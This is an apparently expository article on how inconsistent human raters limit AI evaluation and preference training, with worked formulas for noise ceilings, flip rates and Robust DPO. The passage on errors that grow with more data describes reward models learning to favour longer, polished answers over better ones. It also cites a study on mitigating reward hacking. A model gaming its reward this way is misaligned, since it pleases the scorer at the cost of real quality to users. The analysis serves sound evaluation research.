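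They also report that raters who scored more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Their measure of consistency compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. It does not use repeated ratings of the same request, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy requests could look inconsistent. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing either half therefore changed some verdicts, which shows that the choice of raters matters but gives little evidence about whether the excluded raters contradict themselves.

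### Wording, order and fatigue

PluriHarms gives better evidence about the effect of wording, because three of its pairs were what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average harm ratings of the two versions | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
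| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The results differed across the three pairs. Nearly everyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, and scores near the bottom of a scale are easy to repeat, as they are for rejected wines. For the reactor pair, there was a systematic shift, with raters as a group scoring one version about 15 points more harmful. One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing an automatic shutdown, so some people may have seen a real difference in danger. For the app pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the two averages were almost equal because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

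One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and there were only three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average ratings of the two versions differed by 17.7 points, but only two of the 15 people (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how both figures could be right, and the survey is too small to support a firm conclusion.

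Swapping the order of the two responses never changed a rating by more than one point in Qiu and colleagues' study, which is mildly reassuring. But their raters scored similarity, which is the same in either order, so a rater who reads the left-hand response more carefully may still give the same score. Order could matter more in a preference task, where a rater who habitually favours the left-hand response would choose A when it is on the left and B when the two are swapped. Showing each repeated pair in both orders would reveal this habit.

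Raters in the translation study got faster as they worked, by about 0.2 seconds with each passage. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this to learning, and practice surely helps, but tired or bored people also speed up by reading less closely. We can't tell the two apart from timing alone. If raters were skimming, their later grades should have been less consistent than their earlier ones when they graded the same passages again.

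The raters were certainly inattentive at times. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words and had each rater grade both the original and the damaged version. ESA raters scored the original higher 86% of the time, and MQM professionals 78%. The ESA raters marked the random words as an error in only 56% of cases, and the professionals in 76%. People who miss a string of random words will also miss subtler mistakes, which they may catch on another day.

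### Is rating text easier than tasting?

People who rate AI outputs should in several ways be more consistent than wine tasters. Wine warms up in the glass and varies from bottle to bottle, but a text stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the rater or the surroundings. Raters can go back and check a sentence, while a taster has only a few mouthfuls. Raters also don't have to deal with tannin left in the mouth or the effects of alcohol.

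Other causes of noise, such as contrast and drifting standards, affect people who judge orchids and song contests, and they probably affect people who rate AI outputs too. An overall rating of an AI answer also combines several qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length. A rater who cares most about accuracy on Monday and brevity on Thursday will score the same answer differently, as will a wine judge who changes how much weight to give fruit and balance.

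A rater can also skip half of a long answer, and may skip a different half next time, whereas a taster can hardly avoid tasting the whole sample. Raters must give a number even if they have no view on, for example, whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100. Wine judges at least have practice in forming a view of every wine they are given.

Memory is the hardest problem in measuring raters' self-consistency, because a distinctive paragraph is much easier to recognise than an anonymous glass of wine. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two experiments that varied the time between ratings. Self-consistency fell steadily from one week to two weeks to a month in one experiment, and fell as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days in the other. Fading memory would produce this pattern, and so would real changes of mind. Repeating a rating after ten minutes will therefore tend to make raters look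 too consistent, while waiting two months may mean that a considered change of opinion is counted as noise.

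## How far does rater noise limit AI evaluation?

An AI model can look inaccurate because the people whose ratings it is tested against are inconsistent. If a rater gives the same response 60 one week and 80 the next, no single prediction can match both ratings. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach against such ratings. A model that scores 0.70 has little room to improve if the ceiling is 0.74, and plenty if it is 0.99.

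### The ceiling for scores

Suppose each rating is an item's true score plus a random error. A perfect predictor gives the true score every time. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between prediction and rating is simply the variance of the true scores, so

correlation = variance of true scores / √(variance of true scores × variance of ratings) = √reliability

An imperfect predictor falls short of this in proportion:

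correlation with ratings = correlation with true scores × √reliability

The same rule limits how accurate an inconsistent wine judge can be, but here the noise is in the answer key.

Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling. The average of k independent ratings keeps all the variance of the true scores but only 1/k of the error variance. If one rating has reliability r, then

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

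This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With a reliability of 0.25, one rating gives a ceiling of 0.50, while the average of four gives 0.76.

Differences in taste between raters count as error only when the model has to predict a rating without information about the rater. In the study by Leder and colleagues, women's ratings of artworks correlated 0.71 with their own ratings a week later, so a model that captured one woman's taste perfectly could reach a correlation of √0.71, or 0.84, with her ratings. Two different women's ratings correlated only about 0.2, so a model without information about the rater could reach only about 0.45.

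### How safe does this street feel?

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captions street photographs and uses the captions to sort the streets into three classes of perceived risk. To test it, the researchers collected 3,669 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 494 photographs from Huddersfield, England. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

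To estimate reliability, the researchers randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The correlation averaged 0.356 over 2,000 splits. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 corrects for each half having only half the ratings, and gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set.

They also report a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating. With an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph, the formula gives

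7.4 × 0.138 / (1 + 6.4 × 0.138) = 0.54

and the square root is about 0.74, in line with their published ceiling of 0.737. (The square root of 0.525 is 0.725, so their figures don't match exactly, but the gap is too small to matter.) The single-rating figure is less secure, because 16 photographs had about 64 ratings each while the typical one had 5. With k = 5, a reliability of 0.525 would imply 0.18 for a single rating.

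The system's classes correlated 0.262 with the average ratings, about 36% of the ceiling. Even with unlimited raters, the expected correlation would be only about 0.36. Rater noise lowers the measured correlation somewhat, but most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is due to the system.

Parkinson and colleagues then tried a version that had scored 44% better on a benchmark of 49 images. On the Huddersfield photographs, its predictions correlated 0.250 with the ratings, no better than the original's. The two versions' predictions correlated only 0.155 with each other, and the researchers suggest that some external constraint limited both. Rater noise is unlikely to be that constraint, because averaging two sets of predictions this accurate and this different would give a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings, so neither version had reached a limit.

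### When some items have more ratings than others

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise, which is rarely true. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gets around this by estimating the noise for each item separately. The variance of an item's ratings, divided by the number of ratings, gives the noise variance of that item's average. Then

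rho-Perfect = √((V − N) / V)

where V is the variance of the items' average ratings and N is the mean of their noise variances. If V is 0.50 and N is 0.20, the ceiling is √0.6, or 0.77. Cumlin recommends having at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The square of rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels, which Cumlin calls a test-retest correlation. Cumlin could not find a public dataset that people had rated twice, so instead checked this by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into two groups and treating the groups as separate panels.

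| Dataset | rho-Perfect², from one group | Correlation between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is close, so the estimator predicts well how much two panels will agree. But nobody in the check rated anything twice on purpose, and the estimator counts lasting differences in taste as noise, along with lapses of attention. Rho-Perfect is therefore a ceiling on how well the panel's average can be predicted, and it doesn't measure each rater's consistency.

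More ratings per item do not guarantee a higher ceiling. SOMOS has about 18 ratings per clip and BVCC has 8, yet the ceiling estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula for the full datasets is about 0.68 for SOMOS and 0.94 for BVCC.

The estimator is most useful when a model does badly on one kind of item. Cumlin tested a model that predicts speech quality and found that its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.873 on all clips to 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling that rater noise puts on this correlation also fell, from 0.954 to 0.701. Correcting for noise raises the 0.392 to 0.56, so noisy ratings explain only part of the drop.

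### Beating a typical rater is not reaching the ceiling

Researchers often compare a model with one human rater, which is a much lower standard than the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used recordings of English learners, each scored for fluency by about 80 trained raters. One rating had a reliability of 0.371, but the average of 80 had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. A single rater's scores correlated about 0.62 with the consensus. Uehara's automated scorer reached 0.818, which beat 81% of the raters but was well short of the ceiling.

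In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) plot two lines beside their models' results. The first shows how well a typical rater matches everyone else, and the second shows the square root of the reliability of the average rating. They describe both as ceilings, but only the second limits what a model can achieve.

### The ceiling for choices

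Preference labels need a different calculation, because the rater picks one of two responses instead of giving a score. Suppose a rater prefers response X to response Y with probability p each time, where p is at least one half. If the two choices are independent and ties are not allowed, the rater makes the same choice twice with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

The best a predictor can do is to say X every time, which is right with probability p. Solving for p gives

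highest expected accuracy = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If a rater agrees with themselves 68% of the time, a predictor can match their choices at most 80% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the self-agreement rate because self-agreement compares two noisy choices, while accuracy compares one noisy choice with a noiseless prediction.

This formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If they are not, the ceiling is lower. A rater who is certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin for the others would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but no predictor could be expected to match more than 68% of their choices, since it would get half the coin tosses wrong. So a self-agreement of 68% puts the ceiling somewhere between 68% and 80%, and the rater would have to judge each pair more than twice for us to narrow that range.

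The formula also applies to disagreement between people. If two randomly chosen raters agree with probability A, the formula gives the limit for a predictor whose input doesn't identify the rater.

### What 75 repeats can tell us

The table shows the ceilings that the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies if all pairs are equally hard.

| First choice | Same choice on the repeat | Ceiling | 95% range for the ceiling |
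|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 72 to 91% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 50 to 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 68 to 87% |

The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 "much better" choices, all made by people whose choices were not in its training data. A language model judging the same pairs got 59.6% right. If the ceiling is 85%, the reward model could improve by about 12 points, but the ceiling's range starts at 72%, so the model could have almost no room to improve. The real range is wider because the repeats came from only ten people. Even if the repeats were independent, estimating the ceiling to within 3 points would take more than 400 of them.

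The true ceiling may also be higher than 85%. The formula assumes that there are no ties, but perhaps 14 of the retest's 24 failures were changes to a tie. Excluding those, the raters would have repeated 51 of 61 clear choices (84%), and the ceiling would be 91% instead of 80%. The "much better" labels may also be more reliable than the repeats suggest, because they were selected for a strong first choice, while the repeat could be of any strength.

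### Noisy verdicts can give precise averages

Rater noise limits a model's accuracy on single labels much more than it limits comparisons between whole systems. Averaging many grades, as in the translation study by Kocmi and colleagues, shrinks their independent noise but leaves the real difference between two systems unchanged.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, relies on this. Experts from 44 occupations compared AI-written work with work by a human professional. A single comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts who compared the same pair agreed only 70.8% of the time. But the headline results cover 220 tasks, with three outputs per task from each model and three experts grading each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

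If all the verdicts were independent, a model's win rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. They are not quite independent, because a model may be good at one task and bad at another. If all nine verdicts on a task were as strongly correlated as two experts' verdicts on the same output, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. So although one expert's verdict on one spreadsheet is very weak evidence, a 10-point difference between two models would still be clear.

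### Errors that everyone makes

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rating to the next:

average squared error = bias² + noise variance / n

Here n is the number of ratings, and bias is whatever error they all share.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found signs of such an error in translation grading. They had new people regrade English-to-Russian translations that a major annual competition had graded, using the same method, Error Span Annotation. Another group of professional translators used a more detailed method.

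| | Competition's graders | New graders, same method | Professional translators, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors found per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems they could tell apart (overall scores) | 2 | 6 | 7 |

If graders who spend half a minute on a passage all miss its subtler errors, hiring more of them won't help. The missed errors affect a ranking when one system makes obvious mistakes and another makes subtle ones, but not when graders miss equally many in every system's translations. When Popov and colleagues scored the translations by their errors, the human reference translation came first of eight with the competition's graders but third with the professional translators, whose scores statistically separated all eight.

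Some of the extra errors may not be real, since a slower grader may just be fussier. Some of the changes in rank may also be noise, since seven of the eight systems had overall scores in the competition that were too close to tell them apart. But a fivefold difference in errors found with the same method is much too large to be random variation between passages.

GDPval could have a different kind of shared bias. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names, but experts may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. If many experts shared an opinion of a company, that opinion would affect the average no matter how many experts took part.

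### Agreement between experts in three current evaluations

GDPval, HealthBench and TASTE all depend on expert judgment, and researchers have published agreement figures for each.

| Evaluation | What experts judge | Agreement between experts | Did anyone judge an item twice, independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Whether AI or human work is better | 70.8% | Not reported |
| HealthBench | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | About 78% | No |
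| TASTE | Which of two research proposals is better | About 77% | No |

In GDPval, the 70.8% agreement between experts includes half credit for cases where one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The formula for choices still holds with this scoring, and it puts the ceiling for predicting one expert's verdict between 71% and 82%. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. As they say, this is only 5 points below human agreement, but a grader that always gave the majority verdict might do up to 16 points better. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, probably because their work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so an evaluation's graders can seem to get worse as models improve.

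HealthBench, OpenAI's medical evaluation, includes 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether an AI system's answer met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. Much of the 78% agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two people who said "met" that often at random would agree 65% of the time, so the kappa is only about 0.38. They also quote a range of 55% to 75% agreement from HealthBench's developers, who presumably calculated it differently.

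They attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences in severity and 15.8% to the criterion. They describe the remaining 81.8% as a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality between answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Pattern and occasion noise therefore make up about 59% of the total variance, and about 23% comes from differences between answers that physicians agree on.

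Some of the disagreement came from the questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Missing context and ambiguous wording are easier to fix than medical uncertainty, but they explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

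Each of the 92 labels is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of them. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that the researcher had scored at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence, after discussing them with a colleague. Before filtering or discussion, researchers agreed just 53% of the time. The 77% agreement is also unusual because the two proposals' comparison scores often came from different people. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but that was true of only 50 pairs.

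Noisy labels explain little of Fable 5's shortfall. On the 63 pairs where most of the comparison scores supported the label, it matched the label only 64% of the time. How far it trails researchers is less certain, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 9 points.

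The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion. The discussions give some support to that view, since 17% of disagreements, by an AI model's classification of the transcripts, arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a second reading might correct. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters, and these are more likely to last.

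That breakdown gives only a hint of how much of the disagreement is self-inconsistency. The TASTE researchers scored the proposals again, but only after hearing a colleague's arguments, so their second scores are not blind repeats. Borgohain and Mariathas say they cannot separate lasting differences from occasion noise because no physician saw the same case twice. GDPval reports agreement only between different experts.

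Knowing how often GDPval's experts contradict themselves would change the estimated ceiling on a model's accuracy. Self-inconsistency accounted for about a third of the disagreement over artworks in the study by Leder and colleagues, and about three-quarters in the labelling tasks run by Abercrombie and colleagues. If GDPval's experts fell within that range, each would contradict themselves on 10% to 22% of comparisons. A model that knew each expert's habits could then predict their choices with up to 87% to 95% accuracy, while a model predicting an unknown expert could not be expected to exceed 82%.

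## How far does rater noise limit training on human preferences?

Developers train reward models on preference labels, and a rater who saw the same pair of responses again would sometimes reverse the label. The standard training method allows for this by treating every choice as partly random.

### Why close choices are less predictable

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two things by forming an impression of each and picking whichever impresses them more at that moment. Each impression is the thing's lasting value to the person plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

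P(A over B) = Φ((value of A − value of B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The earlier estimates of how often a wine judge would put two wines in the right order follow from this formula.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. It is the one that developers use to train reward models, where the probability of each choice depends on the gap in reward. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. In both models, the choice becomes less predictable as the options get closer:

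| Gap in reward | Chance of choosing the better response | Chance that two choices match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

### What a rater's switches reveal

We can also use the table in reverse, to estimate the gap between two responses from a rater's choices. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time, the gap is about 1, and if they pick A 98% of the time, it is about 4. If they pick A every time, we learn only that A is better, because a gap of 10 and a gap of 50 fit those labels almost equally well. Some inconsistency therefore helps us estimate how much better one response is.

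Labels on close pairs are the most useful for measuring gaps. With 100 labels on one pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2 if the responses are equally good, but 0.75 if the true gap is 4. Developers rarely collect even two labels on the same pair, so a reward model has to estimate gaps by pooling labels on similar pairs.

These estimates measure gaps in units of the rater's own noise, so a careless rater's preferences look weaker than a careful rater's even if both feel equally strongly. They are also ambiguous when the labels come from many people, because a 60–40 split could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that most people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

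Knowing the size of a preference can improve the trained model even when it doesn't help to predict which response people prefer. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, includes scores from language models for each response, so they knew the gap in score between the two responses in every pair. Some versions of the training required the model to separate the two responses by a minimum margin, and others used labels for which of two preferences was stronger. They then used a reward model to judge how often each trained model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO.

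| Training | Held-out pairs ordered correctly | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Strength labels on random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Strength labels, each preference compared with two weaker ones | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The version that ordered the most pairs correctly did not write the best responses. Chittepu and colleagues think it learned the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones. A fixed margin also beat ordinary DPO, so part of the benefit of margins comes from having any margin at all. When they used the score gaps to weight the pairs instead of to set margins, the win rate was only 53.7%.

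### How many more labels does random error cost?

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the responses are, such as misreading a good answer or clicking the wrong button. For simplicity, suppose that a rater has a usual choice on every pair and that each label has the same probability e, the flip rate, of being the opposite. Count a label as +1 if it matches the usual choice and −1 if it doesn't. The average is

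(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

As long as the error rate e is below one half, the average label still favors the response the rater usually prefers, so enough labels will identify it. But errors multiply that average by 1 − 2e, which makes the preference harder to detect. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the preference as reliably takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

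| Flip rate | Self-agreement | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 0.2 | 25 times |

The rule is approximate, and it works best when the model is learning something that each label barely reflects, such as a slight preference for shorter answers.

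If all pairs are equally hard, the multiplier is also 1 / (2A − 1), where A is the rater's self-agreement. The three-day retest of chatbot users found 68% self-agreement, which gives a multiplier of 2.8. With only 75 repeats, the 95% range for A is 57% to 77%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 7. If about 14 of the disagreements were changes to a tie, leaving them out lowers the multiplier to 1.5.

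When some pairs are harder to judge than others, developers can need more labels to make up for random error. The rater in the earlier example is certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin for the others. If the coin tosses hide real preferences, and the developer can't tell which labels came from coin tosses, only 36% of the signal is left and the developer needs 7.7 times as many labels as it would without random error.

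Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models with and without 25% label noise. They started from two small language models, Gemma and Gemma 2, and measured how many held-out preferences each reward model predicted correctly.

| Starting model | Training comparisons | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 25% noise |
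|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemma | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% |

Training on ten times as many noisy labels worked at least as well as training on the original 40,000. If the noise was random, the rule predicts that four times as many would be enough. Interpolating between the accuracies suggests that Gemma needed about six times as many and Gemma 2 about ten. But each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, and Duan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so this is weak evidence against the rule.

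Extra data helped even more on RewardBench, a standard test that includes unfamiliar kinds of comparison. Noise lowered the two models' scores by 3.4 and 8.2 points with 40,000 comparisons, but by only about 1 point each with 400,000.

Lower flip rates do less damage, at least with a method designed to handle them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, trained reward models using a method that leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar responses. When they raised the flip rate from 5% to 20%, the share of variation the model explained fell from 0.38 to 0.31 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.46 on another and from 0.79 to 0.77 on a third.

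They also used reward models to train language models, and then tried to provoke harmful answers. With their method, one language model gave safe answers to 74.5% of prompts on the HarmBench test, compared with 72.7% with an ordinary reward model. On a second test, the figures were 26.8% and 21.7%. They didn't report results for a language model trained with clean labels, so we can't tell how much the noise reduced safety.

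### Robust DPO

Random flips also make strong preferences look weaker. If a rater would choose A with probability p, and a fraction e of labels then flip, the observed probability is

e + (1 − 2e) × p

With a flip rate of 20%, a 95% preference appears in the labels as 77%, and a 75% preference as 65%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate score gaps of 1.2 and 0.6 instead of 2.9 and 1.1. The estimated gap can't exceed about 1.4, however strong the preference. The order stays the same, but the model loses much of the difference between a strong preference and a mild one.

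Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects for this. In ordinary DPO, a response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write it than before training. The loss for each label is −log p, where p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives that label. Robust DPO replaces this with

loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

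If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (e = 0.2), the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the given label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss for the correct label. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs extra labels.

An alternative, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, weighting the original loss by 1 − e and the reversed loss by e. As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip*, this reduces how hard each label pushes the model by e. The push stops once the model gives the label a probability of 1 − e, so training never pushes that probability all the way to 1 for a label that may be wrong.

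Robust DPO assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that it is below one half, and that it is the same for every pair. Overestimating the flip rate can be harmful. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the developer sets it to 20%. A response that is truly preferred 95% of the time is labeled as preferred 86% of the time, and the correction produces a target probability of (0.86 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 110%. No model can reach that, so training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

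### Errors that more data makes worse

The rule for random error does not hold when errors follow a feature of the responses. Suppose raters tend to mistake length for quality, and choose the worse response 60% of the time when it is much longer. One label on such a pair is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent labels is wrong about 98% of the time, so extra labels reinforce the mistake in the model.

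The overall flip rate doesn't show whether rater noise is teaching the model wrong preferences. If every pair has a flip rate of 20%, enough labels will reveal the preferred response in all of them. If a quarter of pairs have a flip rate of 80% and the rest have a rate of zero, the overall rate is still 20%, but the model learns the wrong preference for a quarter of pairs.

A rater's habit does more harm when it depends on the content of the responses. A rater who favours the left-hand response makes random errors if the developer shuffles the two responses, because the better one is equally likely to be on either side. Shuffling doesn't randomise the errors of a rater who favours long answers, because length is part of the response. Wording can also shift everyone's ratings in the same direction. For example, the raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues scored one version of a request about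 a nuclear reactor as more harmful than the other.

Duan and colleagues found that reward models can learn to favor longer responses. They used test pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length, and it scored the better response higher in only 34% of pairs. On a part of RewardBench called Chat-Hard, which contains many misleadingly attractive wrong answers, ten times as much training data of the same kind raised the Gemma model's accuracy only from 37.3% to 38.0%. The raters may have preferred polished answers, or length may have been easier for the small model to learn than quality.

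Xu and colleagues tested DPO after reversing labels according to rules based on features such as response length and how predictable the text was. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two datasets. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the model ordered correctly. Win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

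| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | | | | | |
| DPO, accuracy | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO, accuracy | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO, win rate | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Robust DPO, win rate | 65.6% | 56.7% | 54.9% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| **HH_Golden** | | | | | |
| DPO, accuracy | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
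| Robust DPO, accuracy | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| DPO, win rate | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| Robust DPO, win rate | 77.3% | 82.8% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 54.1% |

On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 5 points but cut its win rate from 87% to 34%, so preference training made the responses worse. On UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy fell almost to chance when 40% of labels were flipped, yet its win rate was nearly as high as with no labels flipped. A reward model's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well the trained model writes. The rise in win rate beyond 20% flipped labels is too large to come from the choice of 1,000 test prompts, but it may reflect differences between training runs.

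Random flips would probably have done less damage. By the square rule, a 10% flip rate is like losing about a third of the labels. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that this would lower accuracy by less than 1 point, whereas DPO lost more than 6 points on UltraFeedback. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ and Xu and colleagues didn't test the same number of random flips.

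Robust DPO improved accuracy at flip rates of 10% and 20%, but at 40% it did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets. This is unsurprising, because the flips broke its assumption that every pair has the same flip rate. It hardly helped on larger models. With 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 62.9% with ordinary DPO and 59.8% with Robust DPO.

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from its features. Where the estimate exceeds one half, training can reverse the rater's label. With 40% of labels flipped, the method reached 70.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH_Golden. But the artificial errors followed the kind of rule that the method is designed to detect. With real raters, a preference for long answers might be a mistake or a genuine taste, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. Reversing labels that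 reflect a genuine taste makes the model less faithful to what people want.

### Is 39% of a famous dataset wrong?

Pan and colleagues also published "noise ratios" for five preference datasets. The ratios were highest for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and for SHP, which draws on Reddit votes.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
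|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues produced these figures with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model's predictions suggest that a different label is more likely. The noise ratio is the share of samples that Cleanlab flagged, and nobody rated anything twice to produce it. If the model is weak, Cleanlab can flag many correct labels because the model predicts them poorly. Cleanlab can also miss errors that follow a pattern, because the model may have learned the same pattern. If most raters favour long answers, Cleanlab may flag a careful rater's choice of a short one.

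The format of the data may explain much of the gap between the datasets. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table. This suggests that Pan and colleagues labeled each response separately, as good if the rater chose it and bad if not. But a poor response can beat a worse one, and a model given only the winner may reasonably predict "bad". Cleanlab could then flag the label even though the rater made no mistake. SHP is also based on comparisons, while the three datasets with low ratios include scores for individual responses.

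If the 39% figure were a random flip rate, a rater would repeat only 52% of choices, no model could be expected to predict more than 61% of the labels, and a developer would need about 21 times as many labels as without noise. At SHP's 47.8%, the developer would need about 500 times as many, so SHP's 355,456 samples would be equivalent to about 700 noise-free ones. If a reward model predicts well over 61% of HH-RLHF's held-out labels, their random flip rate can't be 39%.

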